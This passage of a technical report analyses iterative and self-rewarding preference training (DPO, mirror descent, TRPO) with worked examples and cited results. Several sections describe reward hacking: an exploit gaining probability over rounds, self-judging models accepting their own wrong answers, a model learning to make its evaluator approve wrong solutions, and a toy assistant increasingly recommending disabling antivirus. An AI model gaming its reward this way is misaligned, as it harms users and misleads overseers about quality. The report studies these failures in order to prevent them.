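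If developers notice the exploit and correct the reward model, the refreshed reference will still contain the effect of the old scores. Suppose they reduce the exploit's reward from 2 to 0 after the third round of the example. In round four, the exact solution would give the exploit a probability of less than 0.1% with a fixed reference, but 6% with the refreshed one. The exploit then fades only because the good response continues to gain. Cancelling the effect of the first three rounds outright would take three rounds at a reward of −2.

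**Full support.** The formula correctly reweights every response, including those nobody has sampled, but actual training learns from finite samples. If the team draws 100 responses to the prompt from the original checkpoint, there is less than a 10% chance that the exploit will appear among them. Shu and colleagues calculate the resulting loss when a team samples once from the reference and then fits a policy to the weighted samples. The best policy restricted to the set of sampled responses S falls short of the optimal penalized objective by β · log(1/π⋆(S)), where π⋆ is the exact optimum. More passes over the same samples can't close this gap. When correct answers have probability p under the reference, making them dominate takes on the order of 1/p samples.

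Refreshing can overcome this limit. Each round makes high-reward responses more common, so the next round's samples are more likely to include them. Shu and colleagues recommend refreshed sampling when the reference's coverage of the target is weak but not zero. With finite data, the β/k equivalence therefore breaks down, and several refreshed rounds can get closer to the optimum than a single round. One round at β = 0.1 has the same exact optimum as ten rounds at β = 1, but a modest sample from the checkpoint may miss the responses on which that optimum concentrates. Ten rounds with fresh samples can work towards those responses gradually, whether they are rare correct proofs or rare exploits.

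In practice, training stops after a finite number of rounds k, and the result is still a regularized optimum, with penalty strength β/k. Stopping is therefore a form of regularization. In the example, the best time to stop is after round three, but the proxy reward can't be used to identify that point because it rises both before and after. Choosing when to stop requires an independent measure of quality, such as fresh human judgements.

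A developer who knows the number of rounds k in advance can compensate by multiplying β by k. Ackermann and colleagues searched over much larger penalties when they reset the reference. For a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, they tried β from 0.2 to 0.4 with resets and from 0.03 to 0.08 without. Their results roughly matched the equivalence for the proxy reward but not for the gold reward, which was higher with resets. The formula describes the final policy under exact optimization, and two training runs that end at the same policy can pass through different policies during training.

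### A claim that the rounds converge elsewhere

A recent proof appears to contradict the k-round formula. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, analyse iterative DPO, in which each round's policy becomes the next reference. They assume that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model with a fixed hidden reward r⋆, and that every round exactly maximizes r⋆ minus the KL penalty. These are the assumptions used above. Yet they conclude that the policy converges towards π⋆ ∝ exp(r⋆), which spreads its probability over many responses, and not towards the highest-reward response alone. (Their π⋆ is this proposed limit, not the optimum of a single round.)

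That policy cannot be the limit, because the next round would multiply it by exp(r⋆/β), which would change it unless every response had the same reward. More generally, a round leaves a policy unchanged only if all the responses it produces have equal rewards, since any difference in reward would change their proportions.

The error is in the last step of the proof. Li and colleagues correctly derive the identity

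KL(π⋆ ‖ π_{k+1}) = KL(π⋆ ‖ π_k) − KL(π_{k+1} ‖ π_k) − (1/β) · (E_{π⋆}[r⋆] − E_{π_{k+1}}[r⋆])

The derivation then drops the final term by assuming that π⋆ maximizes the expected reward, which would make the bracketed difference non-negative. But a policy proportional to exp(r⋆) does not maximize the expected reward. Once the trained policy has a higher expected reward than π⋆, the bracketed difference is negative and the distance can grow.

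In the three-response example, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the supposed limit gives the responses probabilities of 9%, 24% and 67%, for an average reward of 1.58. The policy starts 4.34 nats from this limit. After five rounds it is 0.09 nats away and its average reward is 1.56, so someone who stopped there would think it had converged. It then passes the supposed limit, and the distance grows without bound, from 0.20 nats after six rounds to 1.68 after ten.

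The proof works if π⋆ is a policy that maximizes expected reward. The bracketed term is then never negative, and by the identity the policy approaches the highest-reward response, which agrees with the k-round formula.

Li and colleagues are on firmer ground with SPIN, or self-play fine-tuning, the main subject of their paper. SPIN has no preference labels. It treats responses written by an expert as chosen and the model's own responses as rejected. Here π⋆ is the expert's distribution, and the effective reward in each round is log(π⋆/π_k), the amount by which the current policy falls short of it. The exact update is

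π_{k+1}(y) ∝ π_k(y)^(1 − 1/β) · π⋆(y)^(1/β)

This reward shrinks as the policy improves and reaches zero when the policy matches the expert π⋆, so π⋆ is a fixed point. For β ≥ 1, each round reduces KL(π⋆ ‖ π_k) to at most (1 − 1/β) times its previous value.

For example, suppose the checkpoint gives a response 10% of the time and the expert gives it 50% of the time. With β = 2, SPIN recalculates the remaining correction in every round, and the response's share rises to 25%, 37% and 43%, approaching 50%. If the reward were instead computed once at the start and reused, with the reference still refreshed in every round, the share would rise to 25%, 50%, 75% and 90%, approaching 100%.

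The experiments in the paper cover only imitation. Li and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model for six rounds with a bounded-reward variant of SPIN, and its average score on four benchmarks levelled off after the third round. A plateau is expected when the target is a fixed set of expert answers, and it is not evidence that iterative DPO with a constant reward would stop.

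## Iterative and self-rewarding DPO: when the data and the judge change too

TR-DPO refreshes the reference but trains on the same preference pairs throughout. In iterative DPO, the model also writes new responses in every round, and a judge compares them. The judge may be a person, a reward model, an answer key or, in self-rewarding training, the model itself. The k-round formula still applies if the judge's scores stay the same, but a model that judges itself changes its own reward as it learns.

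### One round, four choices

In each round of iterative DPO, a model generates several responses to each prompt in a batch, and the judge scores them. The developers pair a high-scoring response with a low-scoring one for each prompt, train the model on the pairs with the DPO loss, and repeat the process with the new model. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) classifies this as an on-policy method, meaning that the model learns from its own recent output.

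The word "iterative" covers four separate choices:

- which model generates the responses
- which model or rule judges them
- which checkpoint training starts from
- which policy serves as the reference in the loss

The reference and the starting checkpoint are easy to confuse. The optimum of each round depends only on the data, the judge and the reference, but the starting checkpoint affects the result because real rounds are too short to reach that optimum. A developer can start from the latest model while measuring divergence from the original checkpoint. The log-ratios in the loss are then not zero at the start, and pairs that the latest model already ranks correctly get less weight.

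Published methods combine these choices differently. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) used the latest model both to write responses and to judge them. *LegalDrill* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used pairs written by a stronger model to train small models to answer legal questions. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of a loop in which the latest model's responses are always the preferred ones.

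| Method | Data from | Judge | Training starts from | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Latest model | Latest model | Latest model | — |
| *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* | Latest model and the one before | Answer key | — | Original checkpoint or latest model |
| Li and colleagues (*LegalDrill*) | Stronger teacher model | Teacher; the student's scores filter the pairs | Latest model | Latest model |
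| Roe and colleagues, continual | Latest model (chosen), initial model (rejected) | None; latest always wins | Latest model | Latest model |
| Roe and colleagues, reset | Same | Same | Initial model | Initial model |

A dash marks a choice that the paper's training details don't specify. DPO software usually uses a copy of the starting model as the reference unless the user supplies another, so a method that continues from the latest model has probably refreshed the reference too. Changing the starting model and the reference together makes results hard to interpret. In Roe and colleagues' loop, traits grew reliably in the continual version and mostly did not in the reset version, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the starting model from that of the reference.

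### New data with an old reference

Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, give the data and the reference separate settings. In their model of iterative IPO, a fraction λ of the responses comes from the latest policy and the rest from a fixed source. A second setting, α, controls how closely the reference follows the latest policy. If π₀ is the fixed part of the reference, the exact update in this report's notation is

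log π_{t+1}(y) = α · log π_t(y) + (1 − α) · log π₀(y) + w_t(y)/β + constant

where w_t(y) is the probability that y beats a response drawn from that round's data. A win rate lies between 0 and 1, so one round can add at most 1/β to the log-odds between two responses. Over any number of rounds, the total shift away from π₀ is therefore at most 1/(β(1 − α)).

With a fixed reference (α = 0) and β = 0.1, the limit is 10 nats, however often the developers collect new data. At α = 0.9 it is 100 nats, which is effectively no limit, and at α = 1 there is none. Chen and colleagues prove that with α = 1, if people's preferences follow a sufficiently consistent ranking, the policy ends up giving only the top response. If preferences are cyclic, as in rock-paper-scissors, the policy oscillates when the reference is fully refreshed and any of the data comes from the latest policy.

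They simulated the update on thousands of four-response problems built from human ratings and saw both patterns. The simulations compute each policy exactly, so they leave out the errors a neural network makes when approximating it.

### A fixed and an updated reference on mathematics

*Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* compares fixed and updated reference policies on a task with a reliable judge. It describes training with a fixed reference as optimizing the KL-regularized objective, and training with an updated reference as optimizing the reward alone.

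The models solved problems over as many as six turns, writing Python code and reading the output. The team masked that output in the loss so that the model would not learn to predict it. Training ran for three rounds, each with about 20,000 prompts and 30 attempts per prompt, 20 from the latest model and 10 from the one before. The team paired an attempt that reached the right answer with one that did not. Checking the final answer did not catch attempts in which the model ignored an error in its own code and gave the memorized answer anyway, so the team removed those.

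The table shows accuracy for a Gemma model with 7 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, and on the harder MATH.

| Reference | β | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | — | 77.5% | 46.1% |
| Fixed | 0.1 | 79.9% | 48.0% |
| Updated each round | 0.01 | 81.7% | 50.1% |
| Updated each round | 0.1 | 83.9% | 51.2% |
| Updated each round | 0.5 | 82.8% | 49.7% |

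The team attributes the advantage of updating to the missing penalty, since rewards are more accurate in mathematics than in chat and pursuing them further does less harm. That can't be the whole explanation. If each round were solved exactly, three updated rounds at β = 0.5 would be equivalent to one round at β ≈ 0.17. That is a stronger penalty than the fixed run's β = 0.1, yet the updated run scored higher.

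The fixed run also finished below the updated run's round-one scores of 81.5% on GSM8K and 49.1% on MATH, even though both runs use the original checkpoint as the reference in that round. A penalty should slow later gains rather than reverse earlier ones, so the fixed run may have had an optimization problem. The team tried only one β with a fixed reference, and a smaller one might have narrowed the gap.

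Variety in the data mattered too. At β = 0.01 the model improved most in the first round, then gained less as its attempts became more alike. Taking all 30 attempts from the latest model lowered the final MATH score from 51.2% to 49.5%. With more than 16 attempts per problem, the trained models solved about as many problems as the untrained one. Training had mostly raised the frequency of solutions the model could already find. The team expects a fixed reference to better protect abilities outside mathematics, but tested only mathematics.

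### The model as its own judge

Yuan and colleagues replaced the separate judge with the model being trained. They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to grade answers, producing M₁. For each new prompt, M₁ wrote four responses and graded them out of five for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. It graded each response three times, and the team averaged the scores and paired the highest- and lowest-scoring responses. M₁ produced 3,964 pairs for training M₂, which produced 6,942 pairs for training M₃.

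| Model | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Agreement with human rankings | Average length (characters) | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M₁ | 9.9% | 78.7% | 1,092 | 60.3% |
| M₂ | 15.4% | 80.4% | 1,552 | 59.3% |
| M₃ | 20.4% | 81.7% | 2,552 | 57.7% |

The agreement column attracted the most interest because it suggested that a model could become a better judge by training on its own judgements. But two rounds of self-rewarding added only 3 points, after learning from the human-based grading examples had raised agreement from 65.1% to 78.7%.

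The win rates are harder to assess because GPT-4 judged the responses without a correction for length, and responses more than doubled in length. The later models also did better in a blind human comparison on 50 prompts, but the judges were the paper's authors. The team called its results preliminary. It had run three rounds on one model, had not evaluated safety, and did not know whether reward hacking could occur.

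Later work addressed these weaknesses. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, Meta-Rewarding also trains the model to judge its own judgements and counters the preference for long answers. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) has the model grade individual steps of a solution, because earlier self-rewarding methods did poorly on mathematics.

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on GSM8K with DPO, using the model's own verdicts on its answers. After two rounds, the model accepted 94% of its answers, up from 72%, while its true accuracy stayed at about 20%. When Zhou replaced the model's verdicts with an exact check of the answer, accuracy rose by 3 points and the acceptance rate barely changed. The reward hacking therefore came from the self-judging, not from DPO.

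Zhou had deliberately kept accuracy low by making the model answer without reasoning. In a test where the model could reason, its accuracy was about 84%, and the gap between the judge's acceptance rate and accuracy was only 9 points. A smaller gap is expected here because a judge can overstate accuracy only by accepting wrong answers, and a good model gives few of them.

Adding judges did not solve the problem. A panel of three models from different developers, all of which had to approve, still accepted 55% of the wrong answers after training. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) reports a related failure in which judges share a bias against a kind of answer and the trained model learns to refuse it, even when it can recognize the answer as correct. Using a jury does not remove the shared bias. Zhou cut the judge's acceptance of wrong answers from 72% to 1% by making it commit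 to its own answer before using the one under review.

### A guarantee about confidence

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, offer a theory of why this kind of training improves models instead of ruining them. They replace the written grades with a simpler self-reward, the log-probability that the current model gives a response:

r_t(y) = log π_t(y)

The current model π_t also generates the data and serves as the reference. The proof makes four main assumptions. The class of models must contain the exact solution to each round. On every prompt and in every round, the model's most probable response must have probability at least c, and its log-probability must exceed that of the second most probable response by at least γ. β must be at most of order 1/√n, where n is the number of pairs per round.

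Call the final model unsure on a prompt if it gives its own top response a probability of 1 − δ or less. Fu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the share of such prompts after T rounds is at most of order

1/(γδ√n) · [ 1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2) ]

Here κ₀ is the average, over prompts, of one divided by the original model's probability for its top response, so it is large when those probabilities are low. The second term in the brackets shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, and the team concludes that iteration overcomes a poor starting model. By contrast, in hard cases a single round must leave the model with no high-probability response on a share of prompts of order √(κ₀/n), ignoring logarithms.

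The assumptions undercut that conclusion. The minimum confidence c also applies to the original model, so κ₀ can't be larger than 1/c. The second term in the brackets is therefore never larger than the first, and more rounds can at most halve the bound. A poor original model makes c small, and the 1/√c term remains however long training lasts.

For long responses, c is tiny. If a model gives each token of its top 200-token response a probability of 90%, the whole response has a probability of about 7 in 10 billion. The bound would not be useful until n passed roughly a billion.

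The theorem also concerns the model's confidence in its own top response, whether or not that response is correct. Its reward, total log-probability, differs from the one Yuan and colleagues used. Total log-probability tends to favour short responses because each extra token lowers it, whereas their models wrote longer responses in every round.

### Why self-reward sharpens geometrically

The simplified reward is still useful, because it allows an exact calculation. For any two responses y and y′, the loss in Fu and colleagues' paper fits

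β · [ log(π(y)/π_t(y)) − log(π(y′)/π_t(y′)) ] to log π_t(y) − log π_t(y′)

If the fit is exact, dividing by β and rearranging gives

log π_{t+1}(y) = (1 + 1/β) · log π_t(y) + constant

Each round multiplies the log-probabilities by the same factor, apart from the normalizing constant, so after T rounds

π_T(y) ∝ π₀(y)^((1 + 1/β)^T)

(The paper's stated objective puts a weight of 1/β on the KL term, which would make the factor 1 + β. The loss it actually minimizes gives 1 + 1/β.)

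If the reward function stays fixed, each round adds the same amount to the log-odds between two responses, so they grow linearly. Under self-reward, they grow geometrically because the model's greater confidence after one round produces a larger reward in the next.

The calculation also separates the judge's effect from the reference's. Suppose a model gives answer A 60% of the time and answer B 40%, and β = 2. The self-reward and the reference can each be refreshed every round or fixed at the original model, and the table shows the probability of A in each case.

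| Self-reward | Reference | 1 round | 3 rounds | 5 rounds | 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refreshed | Refreshed | 65% | 80% | 96% | over 99.9% |
| Fixed | Refreshed | 65% | 73% | 81% | 92% |
| Refreshed | Fixed | 65% | 68% | 69% | 69% |
| Fixed | Fixed | 65% | 65% | 65% | 65% |

With a refreshed judge and a fixed reference, A's probability levels off at 69%, but only because β is greater than 1. In general, the log-odds after T rounds are the original log-odds multiplied by 1 + 1/β + 1/β² + … + 1/β^T, a sum that grows without limit when β is 1 or less. At β = 0.1, a common value for DPO, the log-odds grow about tenfold per round with a fixed reference and elevenfold with a refreshed one. So at ordinary penalty strengths, fixing the reference does little to restrain a model that keeps updating its own reward.

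The theorem requires an even smaller β. With 10,000 pairs per round, β would be on the order of 0.01, and one exact round would multiply the log-odds by about 101, turning a 60–40 preference into near-certainty. Later rounds would then have almost nothing left to sharpen, except where earlier rounds fell short of the exact solution.

### When sharpening helps

Raising probabilities to a power greater than 1 never changes their order. Under exact updates, the response that the model initially finds most probable therefore stays in first place and becomes more probable. Sharpening helps on prompts where that response is correct and hurts where it is wrong.

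Suppose a model answers some questions correctly 60% of the time and the others 40% of the time, and on the harder questions it gives the same wrong answer the remaining 60% of the time. If 70% of the questions are easier, its average accuracy is 54%. Full sharpening makes the model always give its most likely answer, so it gets every easier question right and every harder one wrong, and accuracy rises to 70%. If only 30% of the questions are easier, accuracy falls from 46% to 30%. In both cases the model becomes completely confident in every answer, so its confidence no longer helps identify mistakes.

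Sharpening can also help a model generate its most probable response. Many systems generate text greedily, taking the most probable token at each step, which can miss the most probable complete response. Suppose a model has three possible responses. Two begin with the same word and have probabilities of 30% each, and the third begins with a different word and has a probability of 40%. Greedy generation misses the third response because it picks the first word shared by the other two, which has a combined probability of 60%. After two exact rounds of sharpening at β = 1, the third response has a probability of 61%, so greedy generation finds it.

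Reinforcement learning experiments show the same dependence on the starting model. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) studied rewards based on the model's own confidence or on agreement among its answers. At first, rewarding the majority answer worked as well as training on the true answers. Later, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. Within a single problem, training strengthened the model's existing preference instead of correcting it.

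The formula also treats every prompt separately, whereas training a real network on one prompt can change its answers to others. The same paper found that training on a problem the model gets wrong can still improve its answers to other problems. This spillover can also do damage. In *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), the majority answers became less accurate as training went on, and performance then collapsed. Exact sharpening would never make the majority answers less accurate. Training was stable when the team masked out the wrong majority answers, but masking them requires knowing which ones are wrong.

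A little outside information may be enough to keep a model from exploiting its own evaluator. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model trained on its own evaluations eventually learned to make the evaluator approve wrong solutions. Giving the evaluator the true answers for 1% of the prompts prevented this collapse.

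## Trust regions and mirror descent: what limiting each step guarantees

Researchers in optimization and reinforcement learning studied methods that limit each step, but not the total movement, long before anyone trained language models this way. They proved that, under certain assumptions, such steps never lower the reward and eventually maximize it. Their proofs also apply to refreshed references, but concern only the reward being optimized.

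### A refreshed round is a mirror-descent step

Gradient ascent makes a trade-off at every step. It moves in the direction in which the objective rises fastest, but pays for the squared distance from the current point. Mirror descent keeps this trade-off and allows other measures of distance. With KL divergence as the measure, a step that increases an objective J over policies is

π_{k+1} = the policy π that maximizes ⟨∇J(π_k), π⟩ − β · KL(π ‖ π_k)

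The angle brackets mean "multiply the gradient by the policy's probabilities and sum over responses". This term predicts J on the assumption that its slope stays the same as at π_k. (The name says "descent" because the original version minimizes a loss.)

The distance must be a Bregman divergence, which *On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) defines using a strictly convex function h:

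D(p, p′) = h(p) − h(p′) − ⟨∇h(p′), p − p′⟩

D is the height of h at p above the tangent drawn at p′. If h is half the squared length of p, D is half the squared distance between p and p′. If h is the negative entropy, Σ p log p, D is the KL divergence. The choice of h affects which policies an update can reach. *Policy Mirror Descent for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that KL has no upper limit, while some alternatives do. This is why an update under KL can't give probability to a response that has zero probability under p′, while an update under squared distance can.

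For one prompt and a fixed reward, J(π) = Σ π(y) · r(y), so the gradient is simply r, whatever the policy. The mirror-descent step therefore maximizes

E_π[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_k)

which is the penalized objective of preference training with π_k as the reference. One exact round with a refreshed reference is one step of mirror descent with step size 1/β. Training against a fixed reference, however long it lasts, only solves the first step more accurately. *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2020) draws the same connection for a version of PPO that penalizes KL from the latest policy.

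### How quickly the reward approaches its maximum

For any policy p, the penalized objective of round k + 1 equals β log Z − β · KL(p ‖ π_{k+1}), and its maximum is β log Z. Writing out both values and subtracting gives the three-point identity, so called because it connects p, π_k and π_{k+1}:

E_p[r] − E_{π_{k+1}}[r] = β · [ KL(p ‖ π_k) − KL(p ‖ π_{k+1}) − KL(π_{k+1} ‖ π_k) ]

*Optimal Convergence Rate for Exact Policy Mirror Descent* (2023) gives a more general version, an inequality that covers other convex objectives and other Bregman divergences.

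Setting p = π_k shows that the reward never falls:

E_{π_{k+1}}[r] − E_{π_k}[r] = β · [ KL(π_k ‖ π_{k+1}) + KL(π_{k+1} ‖ π_k) ] ≥ 0

Now let p be the policy that always gives the best response, y*. Its KL divergence from π_t is log(1/π_t(y*)). Dropping the last term of the identity, which can only reduce the right-hand side, leaves

r(y*) − E_{π_{t+1}}[r] ≤ β · [ log(1/π_t(y*)) − log(1/π_{t+1}(y*)) ]

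Add up these inequalities for the first k rounds. On the right, neighbouring logarithms cancel, and the total is at most β log(1/π₀(y*)). On the left are k gaps between the best reward and the policy's reward. The last gap is the smallest, because the reward never falls, so k times the last gap is no more than the total:

r(y*) − E_{π_k}[r] ≤ β · log(1/π₀(y*)) / k

In the earlier three-response example, where β was 1 and the exploit started at 0.1%, the bound allows a gap of 0.69 after ten rounds, while the true gap is 0.004. The bound is loose here because the exploit leads the next response by a full point. If it led every other response by only 0.5, the gap would be 0.44, much closer to the bound.

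The bound depends on the original checkpoint only through a logarithm. For a response that starts with a probability of one in a billion, the bound at β = 0.1 is about 2.1/k after k rounds, or 0.02 after a hundred.

*On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods* proves a 1/k rate for tasks with many steps as well. It shows that convergence becomes exponential if the step size grows by a constant factor each round, which amounts to steadily shrinking β.

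### Trust region policy optimization

The calculation above treats a whole response as one choice. Reinforcement learning algorithms usually work with individual actions, such as the next token, and an early action changes which situations come later. This makes the predicted improvement from a large step unreliable. In *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015) worked out how far a policy can move before that prediction can no longer be trusted.

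Their starting point is the advantage A_π(s, a), the amount by which taking action a in state s beats acting as π normally would. In text generation, the state is the prompt plus the text so far. The expected return η of a new policy π̃ is exactly

η(π̃) = η(π) + Σ_s ρ_π̃(s) Σ_a π̃(a|s) · A_π(s, a)

where ρ_π̃(s) measures how often the new policy reaches state s, with less weight on later visits. Nobody has data from the new policy yet, so TRPO uses a surrogate objective, L_π(π̃), which replaces ρ_π̃ with the old policy's ρ_π. The surrogate has the same value and the same gradient as the true return at π̃ = π. A sufficiently small step that raises L therefore raises η, but the gradient alone doesn't show how small is small enough.

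Suppose a model writes two-paragraph answers, and each paragraph independently has a 10% chance of containing a joke. Readers like one joke (reward 1), are neutral about none (reward 0) and hate two (reward −2). The average reward is 0.16. Raising both rates to 20% gives a surrogate of 0.28 and a true reward of 0.24. Raising both to 90% gives a surrogate of 1.12, which is above the maximum possible reward of 1, and a true reward of −1.44. The surrogate is too high because it calculates the benefit of adding jokes to each paragraph as if the other paragraph's rate were still 10%.

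Schulman and colleagues bounded this error:

η(π̃) ≥ L_π(π̃) − C · max_s KL(π(·|s) ‖ π̃(·|s)), where C = 4εγ/(1 − γ)²

Here ε is the largest absolute advantage, and γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that sets how quickly later rewards lose weight. Call the right-hand side M(π̃). At the current policy the KL is zero, so M(π) = η(π). If the next policy maximizes M, then

η(π̃) ≥ M(π̃) ≥ M(π) = η(π)

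and the return can't fall. The KL here runs from the old policy to the new one, the reverse of the RLHF penalty, but *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that the guarantee holds in either direction.

Language-model training usually has no discounting, and at γ = 1 the constant C is infinite. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) derives a bound for responses of at most T tokens. Its penalty is 2ξT(T − 1)D², where ξ is the largest absolute reward and D is the largest share of next-token probability that the update moves in any state. For 1,000 tokens and rewards between −1 and 1, moving 0.1% of the probability gives a penalty of about 2, which is the full range of the reward. The paper also gives a bound based on average divergence, which is tighter for long responses.

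Schulman and colleagues found that the small steps required by the theoretical C would make progress very slow, so the practical algorithm allows larger steps by maximizing L subject to a limit δ on the average KL. This version doesn't guarantee improvement at every step. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) provides a weaker guarantee, a δ-dependent limit on how much a single step can reduce the return.

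PPO's limit is looser still, because it only stops rewarding movement once the probability ratio of a sampled token leaves a set range, typically 0.8 to 1.2. In an example from Qi and colleagues, a token that rises from 0.001% to 0.1% has a ratio of 100 and triggers the limit, though hardly any probability has moved, while one that falls from 99% to 80% has a ratio of 0.81 and may not trigger it. *Stale but Stable* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) adds that even a real reduction in divergence doesn't ensure that an update is an improvement, because the predicted gain still has to exceed the penalty.

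### From steady improvement to the optimum

A return that never falls could still get stuck at a poor policy. Neu, Gómez and Jonsson (2017), in *A Unified View of Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, obtained a stronger result by reading TRPO as approximate mirror descent. The approximation is the one in the surrogate, which ignores the change in how often the policy visits each state. With a KL penalty in place of the constraint, the update has a closed form:

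π_{k+1}(a|s) ∝ π_k(a|s) · exp( A_{π_k}(s, a)/β )

This is the exponential tilt again, with the advantage as the reward and the latest policy as the reference. Neu and colleagues showed that it matches an older algorithm, MDP-E, whose guarantees imply that the policy converges to the optimum. The result assumes exact advantages and a finite task that doesn't change.

They also compared fixed and moving references in a small grid world, where the largest of three rewards was the furthest away. A method with a fixed, uniformly random reference and a fixed penalty did not learn the best route at any penalty strength they tried. Methods that penalized distance from the latest policy sometimes learned it at intermediate strengths. However, a random reference is much less useful than a fine-tuned language model, and the reward in a grid world is correct by definition.

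Abdolmaleki, Springenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation*, split the same step in two. Their algorithm, MPO, first computes an improved policy q by tilting the current one:

q(a|s) ∝ π_k(a|s) · exp( Q(s, a)/α )

Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a and then following π_k, and α plays the role of β. MPO then trains the network to imitate q, and the trained network becomes the centre of the next step. With exact Q values and small enough gradient steps, the penalized objective provably never falls and converges to a local maximum. That objective is the return of q minus a penalty for its distance from the network's policy, so this result does not directly guarantee that the network's own return rises at every step.

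The version of MPO tested on simulated robots replaces the penalty with a limit on KL. The penalty's weight, α, is hard to choose because rewards and KL have unrelated scales, whereas a limit in nats means much the same thing in every task. The change seems to make little difference, and Neu and colleagues describe the constrained version of TRPO as differing from the penalized one only in its learning rate.

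### A penalty and a constraint respond differently to noise

For a single update, a KL penalty of the right strength can give the same policy as a KL constraint. But that strength depends on the estimated advantages, so the two methods behave differently over many noisy updates. *Optimization Issues in KL-Constrained Approximate Policy Iteration* (Lazić, Hao and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this with a choice between two actions with noisy rewards.

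With two actions, a limit on each step uses only the sign of the estimated difference between them, while a penalty also uses its size. Suppose the policy picks the better action 90% of the time, but an unlucky batch of data suggests that this action is worse by 0.1. With a penalty of β = 2, the policy's log-odds move by 0.05, and it still picks the better action 89.5% of the time. With a limit of 0.5 nats and no penalty, the policy moves as far as it can toward the other action, and the probability of picking the better one falls to about 43%. It would fall just as far if the data suggested that the better action was worse by 10.

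Over many rounds, the penalized policy depends on the sum of all the estimates, so independent noise averages out. The constrained policy does not converge, because one misleading batch can undo its progress. In one simulation, the better action led by 0.5, the noise had a standard deviation of 1, and each batch had 20 trials. By the paper's formula, the estimate has the wrong sign in at least 13% of such batches. Lazić and colleagues proved that the constrained method's total loss from wrong choices grows in proportion to training time, while the loss under mirror descent grows more slowly.

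The contrast was milder with neural networks on simulated control tasks. Every method did well on the easiest task. On harder tasks, the constrained method found good policies but tended to learn more slowly and oscillate near the best result.

A fixed KL limit per round is therefore no more cautious than the β penalty, because it lets the policy move all the way to the limit in response to a difference that may be noise. The penalty's advantage, however, applies only to errors that vary between rounds.

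### The guarantee covers only the measured reward

Mirror descent never lowers the expected reward if the reward stays fixed, every round is solved exactly over all responses, and π₀ gives y* some probability. Under these conditions, the gap between the expected reward and its maximum also shrinks at least as fast as 1/k. TRPO never lowers the expected return if the advantages are exact and each new policy maximizes the lower bound on the return, with the full theoretical penalty. The expected return is an average over starting states, so the results for some prompts may still get worse.

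In both theorems, the reward is whatever number the optimizer receives, so the proofs would be the same with a different reward.

Suppose people ask an assistant how to speed up a slow computer. It suggests closing unused programs in 99% of its answers and turning off the antivirus software in the other 1%. The reward model gives the first suggestion a score of 0 and the second a score of 1, because turning off the antivirus software makes computers feel faster. Nobody measures the infections that follow, which cause an average of 100 units of harm per antivirus answer. At β = 1, exact refreshed rounds give the following results.

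| Rounds | Answers that suggest turning off antivirus | Proxy reward | Unmeasured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.01 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.03 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 17% | 0.17 | 17 |
| 5 | 60% | 0.60 | 60 |
| 10 | 99.6% | 1.00 | 99.6 |

Every round raises the proxy reward, as the theorem guarantees, but it also raises the cost, even though no round moves the policy more than 0.13 nats. A larger β would only delay the same outcome, by the k-round tilt formula.

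A small step changes the expected value of any quantity c by approximately Cov(r, c)/β, where r is the reward, β is the penalty strength, and the covariance is over the current policy's responses. If c measures harm and higher-scoring responses tend to be more harmful, the step increases expected harm. A stronger penalty makes this increase smaller but does not eliminate it.

Limiting the size of a step limits how much damage it can do. If a cost lies between 0 and c_max, an update that moves the policy by K nats of KL divergence can raise the expected cost by at most c_max · √(K/2). In the fifth round of the example, this bound is 25 and the actual increase is 24. A developer who checks for infections after every round could therefore stop in time. If the developer can measure the cost, a method such as *Constrained Policy Optimization* can also limit it directly during training.

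### Centring the step on the policy that generated the data

Another problem in large training systems is that the current policy may not have generated the training data. Separate machines often generate text with a copy of the model that is several updates old. Even with identical weights, the generation and training software can assign slightly different probabilities to the same text.

Qi and colleagues tested where to centre the trust region in this situation. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems it could already solve, so a stable algorithm should approach 100% accuracy. Methods without a trust region collapsed, even at very low learning rates. A trust region centred on the probabilities used to generate the responses kept training stable. When they instead centred it on probabilities that the training software recomputed from the same weights, the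 mismatch between the two systems grew and performance collapsed.

This agrees with the theory, since the improvement bound compares the new policy with the one that supplied the data. The damage came from at most 0.5% of updates, those that cut the probability of a token in a low-scoring response by more than 50 percentage points. Blocking them was enough to stabilize an otherwise unconstrained method.

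The method, which limits estimated divergence instead of PPO's probability ratio, also raised the score from a learned reward model faster than a PPO-style baseline did. This faster optimization is an advantage only to the extent that the reward model is accurate.

Older data makes the problem worse. Yang and colleagues at Tencent compared a run that updated the generating model's weights after every training step with one that updated them after every eight. The first run's benchmark score stayed near 0.30, while the second's peaked near 0.34 and then fell to about 0.14. The team improved stability by tightening PPO's limit for the tokens with the greatest mismatch.

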